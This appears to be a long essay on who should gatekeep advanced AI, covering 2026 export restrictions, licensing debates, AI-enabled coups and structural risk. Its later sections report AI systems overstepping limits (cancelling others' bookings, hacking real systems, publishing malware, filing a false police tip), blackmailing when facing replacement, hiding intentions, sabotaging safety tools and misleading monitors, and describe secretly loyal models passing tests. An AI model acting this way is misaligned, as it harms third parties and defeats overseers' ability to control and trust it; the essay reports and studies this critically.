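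Toner also criticises people on the open-source side who stop at this point, because the attacks would still be possible. She proposes preparing during the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping critical infrastructure operators change their practices, building defensive products with the best models, and planning for recovery after large attacks. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing medicines that work against many viruses. She offers these suggestions as a sketch, since she is not a specialist in either field.

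*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, gives a more general account of such preparation. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of availability. A society can make harmful use less likely, prevent attempts from causing harm, or limit the damage afterwards. To protect a hospital from hackers, police might pursue ransomware gangs, technicians might patch its systems, and staff might rehearse treating patients without computers, which would help even if every estimate of the attackers' abilities turned out to be wrong.

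The restricted release of Mythos Preview was the first big test of a buffer in cybersecurity. In June Anthropic invited roughly 150 more organisations to use the model (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). GPT-5.5 was on sale from April and GLM-5.3 was available by October, so the buffer lasted six or seven months at most, and probably less.

That was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws, but far too short for the volunteers who still had thousands of reports waiting in November. Security researchers usually give a developer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and when a patch comes sooner they wait about another 45 days so people can install it. A researcher could find a flaw in August and follow that convention, and the flaw could still be open when GLM-5.3 arrived. The buffer helped, and a longer one would have helped more, but much of the work depended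 on a few people who had other jobs.

Defenders have had a longer warning in biology. Toner thought the buffer for models that could help novices create known pathogens had already begun. She cited OpenAI's statement, in the safety report on its Deep Research system, that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. The later laboratory trial suggests that people had more time than that statement implied. But developing vaccines and building factories can take years, so the buffer may run out before defenders have anything to distribute.

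Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay open releases for a while, or researchers can forecast a dangerous ability before any model has it. Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build and an open model appears six months after the first dangerous one. If work on the defence starts when the first model appears, people are exposed for 18 months. Delaying the open model by three months reduces that to 15, while starting work a year earlier, based on a good forecast, reduces it to six. But forecasts can be wrong, and governments seldom spend heavily on a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated.

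This position is closer to restriction than it appears in public debate. Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders have time to adapt. She supports that kind of delay too, but opposes a permanent attempt to control who has a given ability, which she thinks would be ineffective and a threat to freedom.

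She accepts that preparation might fail. A new technique could suddenly make models that everyone already has much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Infrastructure operators might be unable to change their practices in time. If AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting as dangerous tools spread, but none of dealing with machines more capable than people. She is much less confident that adaptation would protect them from AI that tried to take control.

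## Who decides who may have the capability

Toner opposes permanent controls on AI partly because she thinks they would threaten freedom. But even a six-month restriction requires a company or government to decide who may have the capability in the meantime.

Gatekeepers gain power whether or not they choose well. They can favour their friends, demand something in return for access, or keep the best version for themselves. Sorting people into good actors who should have the capability and bad actors who shouldn't overlooks this possibility, because it assumes that whoever does the sorting is a good actor. The earlier example of screening a million users relies on the same assumption, since it takes for granted that the developer wants to let in few attackers and shut out few honest people.

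### The company as gatekeeper

Until June 2026, AI companies mostly decided for themselves who could have a capability. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes one such decision. Anthropic's researchers use Fable and Mythos to automate much of their work on building better AI, but Anthropic gave Fable safeguards that stop customers from using it to develop their own frontier AI.

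A company that fears a reckless race has good reason not to give everyone a tool that would speed it up. But a company that only wanted to stay ahead of its competitors would restrict access too, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the restriction. The restriction also becomes more valuable to the company as AI does more of the research, because the best current model is then the main tool for building the next one.

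Customers can try another company, such as OpenAI, which has a looser policy. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI can do for them. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The same objection applies to Dario Amodei's stricter choice. Competition limits what each company can demand of its customers, but it doesn't give the public a say in how much danger to accept.

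Companies sometimes turn away their own government as a customer. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and in early 2026 the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk" on national security grounds, as Bove reported.

The department has a serious argument. Voters can remove a government that misuses its army, but they can't remove Anthropic's managers, and a supplier that can rule out particular operations has some control over defence policy. Anthropic's defenders can answer that surveillance law was written when no government could read every message in the country, and that a company is free to turn down a contract. The department could have ended the dispute by buying from another supplier, which it also did. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing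 System*, OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. The designation went further by punishing Anthropic for refusing, in full view of every other AI company.

### A voluntary order and a secret letter

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the government a role in deciding who gets new models. President Trump signed it on 2 June. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and the government helps choose those partners.

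The framework was voluntary. Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier draft had a 90-day window, and Lawfare thought the most telling objection to it was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Altman said the final version "gets the balance right". Olaizola Rosenblat argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that Trump should have made the framework compulsory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part. According to Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have made the framework compulsory without statutory authority, and courts would have blocked any attempt.

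Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different statute, an export law, to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and, by Anthropic's account, gave no specifics about the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order cut off everyone else too because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

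Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis for the order "novel and uncertain". The department used a procedure for confidentially telling a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The regulation it cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered nearly all foreigners everywhere. To cover foreigners inside the United States, the department also had to treat using a model as receiving its technology. But Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

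Officials could reply that distillation lets users extract much of a model's ability from its answers. But the same rules exempt compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted it a week later. A gatekeeper with doubtful authority can therefore enforce its decision for as long as a lawsuit takes, which in AI may be most of the period when the decision matters.

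The order also kept out foreign nationals whom few Americans would call bad actors, including the British staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses the order as a case of gatekeeping and notes that it came only three days after Anthropic launched Fable.

### How the models came back

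On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", in the company's words (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Bove put the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable remained unavailable until 1 July.

*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had said there was no requirement for approval. *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick credited Anthropic with taking steps to address the models' risks. Axios found it unclear what the company had changed to satisfy the department. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models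 before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the change was in Fable's safety and how much was in Anthropic's willingness to cooperate.

The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, but did not order it to. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it gave access only to what it called "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that access was limited to around 20 partners, that the government had to approve each customer, and that OpenAI had not expected such severe restrictions. Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", in a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*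 (2026). The administration agreed to a broad launch on 8 July.

By mid-July, the White House was also dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources and summarised in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The companies reportedly needed its approval for the partners in Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

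Officials finished the framework that Trump had ordered in early August but did not publish it. According to the AI Now Institute, they shared the details only with participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to see it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was still refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

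### A licence in all but name

The technology policy specialist Adam Conner argues that the government has built a licensing system without admitting it. He published the argument through the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and again in Lawfare in October. None of the steps creates a licence by itself, he writes, but together they let the president set the standards a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. OpenAI was free to refuse the June request, but the government had just shut off a competitor's best products, so Conner considers the arrangement voluntary in name only.

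Conner worries mainly about what an administration could do with this power in secret. It could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one. It could hold back a company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or demand that a model give certain political answers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank on the other side of politics, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that officials can extract concessions from a company that needs only their approval to earn revenue, and it fears that Washington could come to control the answers AI products give, as Beijing does.

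Conner doesn't claim that any of these possibilities has happened. The delays were also short, at 18 days for Fable and 12 for the wider release of GPT-5.6. But if an administration did favour its allies, the secrecy that worries Conner would also hide the evidence. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists basic questions that outsiders still couldn't answer in October, such as which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

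The government's case is that Anthropic had released a powerful hacking tool with faulty safeguards, and that hostile states might use it before any court or legislature could act. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the problem and had lost the government's trust. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so officials may have tried persuasion first. A Commerce Department spokesman said the department had spent the two weeks making sure that America stayed ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

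Even the critics accept that government intervention may sometimes be justified. Conner thinks another administration might have acted the same way against Mythos, and might have been right to. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The dispute is therefore mostly about how officials used the power. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained to Politico of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks earlier and so had never hired the experts they needed.

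A restriction on a particular model loses much of its value within months, once open-weight models catch up, but the power to impose restrictions remains. If each new administration has a 5 per cent chance of seriously abusing that power, the chance that at least one of the next five will do so is about 23 per cent, even if every restriction so far has been sensible. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows why someone who completely trusts the current administration should still care about the rules that bind the next one.

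### How a small group could seize power

Gatekeepers can also abuse a capability by using it themselves. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied the worst case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that AI more capable than humans could let a few people, or even one, take over a country, including an established democracy.

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out instructions and technicians to keep things running. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of cooperating. All 100 will cooperate only about 0.6 per cent of the time. If AI can do 90 of those jobs, the plotter needs just ten people, and the chance that all of them cooperate rises to about 60 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, since real people watch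 what others do before they choose sides, but they show how much protection comes from needing many people's consent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways that AI could remove this protection. In one, a head of government or a general could openly replace soldiers and staff with armed drones and other AI systems that obey only him.

Someone inside an AI company could also give its models a secret loyalty. The models would behave normally in every test, and the army and civil service would adopt them without knowing whom they served. If those models then helped train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

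The third route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could have sole use of AI far better than people at hacking, strategy, persuasion and designing weapons. They could use it to gain influence gradually, and might not need to use force until nobody could resist.

These plotters might not look like bad actors beforehand. A chief executive with an excellent reputation would pass any screening for access to his own company's model, because he runs the screening. Sutskever and Brockman had a similar worry in 2017, when Musk asked them for initial control of OpenAI.

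Most of the government's decisions in 2026 were about who a company could release a model to. In the Brennan Center brief *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". The 30 days in Trump's order end on the date a company plans to give the model to other partners, so a company that kept its best model for its own staff would have no such date.

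The order also puts the government among the first to have each new model. It calls for appropriate limits on how officials use the model, but Trump left the officials to work out the limits themselves. In a memorandum three days later, he told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. This may be good for defence, but it also means that the people who decide who gets a model have it before almost everyone else.

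Restrictions meant to keep out attackers can increase the risk that insiders use AI to seize power. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, it also kept the model from academics, opposition parties and most foreign governments, who might have noticed what insiders could do with it or used it to protect themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing advanced systems with several independent groups, auditing models for secret loyalties, and training them to refuse to help with a coup. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single company could control all of those systems through secretly loyal models.

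People still do most of the work in armies and ministries, so nobody could carry out such a coup with the AI of 2026. Competing companies also have models nearly as good as the leader's, which makes exclusive access hard to keep. But if AI speeds up its own development inside one laboratory, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now. A plotter would have to dismiss the people who might notice if the AI began to pursue its own aims, so an attempted coup could end with nobody in control. The safeguards Davidson and his colleagues propose should be easier to introduce while leaders still depend on people who can insist on them.

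### When an extraordinary power is justified

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, offer a way to judge how exceptional a government's intervention is. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the June order was still a rumour, they name three factors. An intervention is more extraordinary if it

1. restricts something because of harm that people expect, instead of harm that has already happened;
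2. limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm; and
3. bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through emergency powers.

An intervention can be extraordinary without meeting all three tests, and meeting them doesn't make it wrong. It needs a stronger justification the more tests it meets and the more good alternatives exist.

The letter of 12 June meets all three. The government had not pointed to any attack carried out with Fable, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and officials acted through a confidential letter. The June order does much better, at least as written, because companies could decline testing before release. Kapoor and Narayanan considered such voluntary testing a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

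Like Toner, though, they expect controls to become steadily more intrusive. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to go from export controls to licensing new models, then to restricting open weights and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask anyone proposing such controls to say where they would stop.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is encryption, software that scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. The US government once restricted its export because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention dynamite, a less reassuring case. After its invention, terrorists used it widely, and Americans accepted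 a permanent expansion of federal surveillance.

The second test is the weakest because it treats an AI company as an innocent toolmaker whose customers might misbehave. That describes the argument over Fable fairly well. But if the danger is that a company's executives will use a model to seize power, or that its staff will lose control of it, then a restriction on the company falls on the people who would be responsible. The first test also has a problem, because any action to prevent a coup has to come before the coup happens.

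Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into making hospitals, power grids and other systems more resilient to attacks, whoever carries them out. They acknowledge that governments prefer to restrict companies because a president can do that acting alone, while resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the federal government handles badly. But improving hospital software does little to stop a gatekeeper from misusing power, so that danger needs separate rules.

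### Rules for everyone, including the gatekeeper

The best reply to the gatekeeper problem is a law that applies to anyone who builds a model with certain capabilities or uses one in certain ways, without trying to judge who is good. For example, every developer whose model passes a set test of hacking ability would have to protect the weights from theft, let outsiders test the safeguards and report serious incidents. Officials would check whether the developer had done these things, whatever its reputation.

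Such rules also need to bind the people who enforce them. A company that a regulator turned down would get written reasons by a deadline and could appeal to an independent court. At present it has little basis for a challenge, because Trump's order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever an administration restricts a model, and perhaps to have the power to overrule the restriction. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include the protections that American law gives speech, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Those protections generally include definite standards and a prompt hearing in court.

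A government hacking test has to stay classified, or attackers could learn from it and developers could train their models to pass it. Tech Policy Press suggests adding a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the government is reviewing them.

Amodei has also proposed placing outside auditors and evaluators inside the companies, where they can see what a company does with models it hasn't released. They could check whether executives have used a model without leaving records, or whether anyone has tampered with its training. Whistleblowers matter because auditors see mostly what a company shows them. An employee who knows that a colleague has given a model secret instructions may be the only person who can reveal it, and she is unlikely to do so if the company can sack or sue her.

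Rules based on conduct still need someone to interpret them. The European Union requires all providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, whoever the provider is. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the duty depends on how officials read one definition. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain why. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI considers voluntary reports "insufficient", so he wants the United States to make incident reports compulsory, with the power to investigate and a clearer view of how companies use models internally.

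### The accord and the bills

So far the US government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *What's In A Name?* (by the law firm Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes as voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported the first firm dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

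The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards those auditors might check are due. A company that pays its auditor and can replace it also has some influence over how thorough the audit is. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and governments manage it with licences, liability and public inspectors. The accord is still better than having no auditors, but it covers only companies that chose to sign, and they can stop cooperating if the politics change.

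Three stronger proposals are before Congress, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Measure | What distinguishes it | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies hire outside auditors | The companies' choice of auditor and their willingness to continue |
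| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | The companies' own standards and the regulator's idea of what is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | The officials who approve, and what companies do with models they don't release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm that models do to third parties | The companies during the 18 months before most measures start, and the evaluators' superiors after that |

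Trahan's bill would burden companies the least, but it would let a regulator block a model without having set binding standards, which gives the regulator a lot of discretion. A company might not know what it had to do to avoid a ban, which was roughly Anthropic's position in June. Schiff's bill would replace the informal approvals of 2026 with formal legal ones, which is an improvement if refusals come with reasons and a right of appeal. Approval before release doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

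The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill with one Republican backer, comes closest to what Toh and Arnold ask for, because its evaluators would be inside the companies. The bill would also make developers pay when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Victims could bring these cases themselves, so the outcome would depend less on any official's opinion of the company. The government could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. That might prevent a dangerous lead, but a president could use it to hold back one company while its competitors caught up. A limit therefore needs the same written reasons and appeals as a refusal.

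None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. OpenAI has proposed writing recent state laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then barring states from adding to them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but it would leave one gatekeeper where there are now several. State regulators can compensate for a federal regulator that is too lenient towards its friends, but only the courts or Congress can help a company that the federal regulator has unfairly shut out.

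All three bills also place the new regulator in the department that sent the letter of 12 June. A government evaluator inside a laboratory would be well placed to catch an executive who was secretly training a model to obey him. But if the executive were doing this for the White House, the evaluator would be reporting to officials who work for the president. Members of Congress and judges could still act on the report, but only if someone was willing to tell them about it.

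## Harms that need no bad actor

Many of the dangers people expect from AI do not require a bad actor, so sorting actors into good and bad does much less to reduce them. For example, a government evaluator looking for disloyal executives at a laboratory might instead find a model doing something that nobody had asked for. Screening the laboratory's staff and customers would not have prevented this.

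### Misuse, accident and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguish three ways AI can lead to harm. Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean to hurt someone. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended. Structural risk comes from how a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives, which can push even careful and well-meaning people into dangerous choices.

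Separating good actors from bad works best against misuse. Criminals can use deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) to trick people into handing over money or passwords. If the company that runs a voice-cloning tool can identify a fraudster and refuse him, it prevents his crimes without denying the tool to anyone else.

Vetting the people who use AI does little to prevent accidents. In August 2026 the security firm Aikido re-created an incident in which an AI agent had been booking a gym class for a software developer. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the agent got around the simulated gym's booking limit in nine of ten test runs, and in two of them it cancelled somebody else's reservation. A background check on the developer would not have helped, because the developer only wanted a place in a class. A more restrained agent would have prevented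 the harm, and so would a booking system that did not let users cancel other people's reservations.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railways of 1914. Europe's railway timetables were so interlocked that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Many scholars think this helped turn a crisis into a world war, though historians still debate how much. The trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them. AI could create similar pressure if it helped hackers more than defenders. A government that only wanted to protect itself might then break into its rivals' networks in peacetime, for fear that it would be too late once a crisis began.

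One way to tell structural risk apart from misuse and accidents is to ask what would happen if a single person behaved differently. If a fraudster chose to be honest or an engineer took more care, much of the danger from misuse or accidents would go away, but structural risk would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

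A single disaster can have several kinds of cause. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They worried that oversensitive brakes would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Nobody wanted the crash, but the engineers had knowingly taken a risk under pressure from their employer and the market. A test for people who want to cause harm would not have identified them.

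### Whether a superintelligence would take after its builder

Accidents would be most serious with a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think that one built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, they reject the idea of making sure that the good guys have the lead. Their argument has four premises:

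1. Current methods don't produce AI that does what its builders intend.
2. People would normally need a lot of trial and error to solve such a problem, but an error with a superintelligence would be fatal.
3. AI engineers don't understand their systems nearly well enough to succeed without it.
4. A superintelligence with aims its builders didn't intend would kill everyone.

If all four are true, the builder's good intentions make no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI doesn't get its preferences from whoever happens to be closest to it. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its aims into it directly, and a system could score well for many reasons, only some of which its developers would like. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI engineers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who neglected their safety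 manuals but had a reactor that scientists understood, whereas nobody can yet write such a manual for AI.

There is some evidence for the first premise. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on real programming tasks. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do any of this.

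People who think alignment is tractable can accept that result. They expect AI to improve in steps, so that developers find failures in weaker models, fix them and apply what they learned to stronger ones. More careful developers would then have fewer failures. Dario Amodei's belief that another year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk depends on a similar expectation.

They can also point to problems that developers have reduced. In 2025 tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96 per cent of scenarios, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals, according to The Jerusalem Post. The company has since made substantial progress on those tests, according to a later study on its alignment blog. The same study describes other failures, including AI agents that altered records, hid a code change or tried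 to steer a human colleague. Developers can evidently train away a particular kind of misbehaviour once they know about it, but doing so doesn't show them what else to look for.

The conclusion that the builder doesn't matter requires alignment to be close to impossible, and not just difficult. The invented numbers below show why.

| How hard alignment is | Careful developer keeps control | Careless developer keeps control | Gain from choosing the careful one |
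|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly impossible | 1% | 0% | 1 point |
| Hard | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Easy | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

A developer's competence and care matter most when alignment is hard but achievable. When alignment is easy, almost anyone can control what they build. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the top row. Someone who agrees with them that engineers are poorly prepared, but thinks a careful laboratory has an even chance of success, should care a great deal about which laboratory builds powerful AI.

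### What Claude did on real websites

Some of the best evidence about how well developers control their models comes from mistakes they have disclosed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models running commands on other people's servers, submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

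In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, among other things, but did not forbid submitting forms. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September.

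In another case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project and queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The company thought the cases had minimal real-world impact.

Anthropic took some earlier incidents much more seriously. In September it assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but someone had set up the exercises wrongly and left them connected. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. But when researchers re-ran parts of the episode with clearer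 signs that the internet was real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Something similar happened when Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

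So even a developer known for caution doesn't fully control its models. It may also not know what they will do, since Anthropic found no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release. In July the company described the first three hacking incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude had written that it thought the internet was simulated. By September Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

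These incidents are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would have goals its makers never intended. In all four hacking incidents, the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to evade oversight. Its earlier risk assessment of Mythos Preview had similarly concluded that the model lacked "dangerous coherent goals", though Anthropic had seen it misbehave to finish difficult tasks. The company was judging its own product both times, though it also agreed to an independent investigation of the hacking incidents by METR. But even without unintended goals, a powerful enough system could do enormous damage just by pursuing an ordinary task as recklessly as Mythos 5 did.

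It is also hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other incidents as serious as those four, so they seem extremely rare. In the British tests, though, Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of runs. The results probably differ because the behaviour is rare in ordinary work but fairly common when a model has a hard hacking task, an internet connection and no safeguards. The scan may also have missed cases, because Claude did the final review. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

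The results give mild support to the idea that careful developers do better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. However, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave if the harm were real.

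Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Anthropic improved its models by trial and error, after an accident that everyone survived, and that is the method they think nobody can use on a superintelligence. The disagreement is therefore about how much developers can learn from weaker models before they build one that could do irreparable damage. Developers got a warning in 2026 while the damage was still small, but it came from accidents rather than from their tests. The choice of developer matters most when alignment is hard but achievable, as it appears to be for current models. The two sides disagree about whether that will still be true of a superintelligence, and incidents like these won't settle the question.

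### Losing influence through sensible decisions

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could leave people with little control over their future even if it always did as it was told. They don't assume that any AI rebels or that anyone plots a coup.

Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, who can strike, and businesses need customers, who can shop elsewhere. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reasons to keep the public healthy, educated and reasonably content. Culture also depends on people to create it and pass it on. If AI can do all of this work, people lose much of their bargaining power, even if their legal rights stay the same.

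Harm could come from decisions that each make sense. A company replaces most of its staff because AI is cheaper and better, and its competitors have to follow or go bankrupt. The government then gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from taxes on wages, so it has more reason to please the companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil money and can neglect their citizens. Officials let AI draft laws because it is faster, and voters let AI explain the laws because the texts are too long to read. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby against rules that would protect workers.

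In Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's study of coups, a plotter uses AI to avoid needing the cooperation of many people. That need protects against abuses of power, and here it disappears without anyone plotting to remove it, so there is no bad actor to screen out.

Suppose ten countries are each deciding whether to hand most of their economy and administration to AI. Each country that does so gains 3 from faster growth, but every country, including itself, loses 0.5 because people everywhere have less influence over a world economy that relies on them less. Each country therefore gains 2.5 by going ahead, whatever the others do. But if all ten go ahead, each ends up with 3 − (10 × 0.5), or −2, so they would all have been better off refusing. A country that refuses alone ends up with −4.5, while the other nine get −1.5 each. Wiser leaders who refused in one country would prevent only a tenth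 of the damage, and would leave their own citizens 2.5 worse off than if they had gone ahead.

An obvious objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. If their AI systems do what people want, people can ask those systems to warn them when they are losing influence and help them regain it. It is hard to see how people with such capable and loyal advisers would end up in a world none of them wanted.

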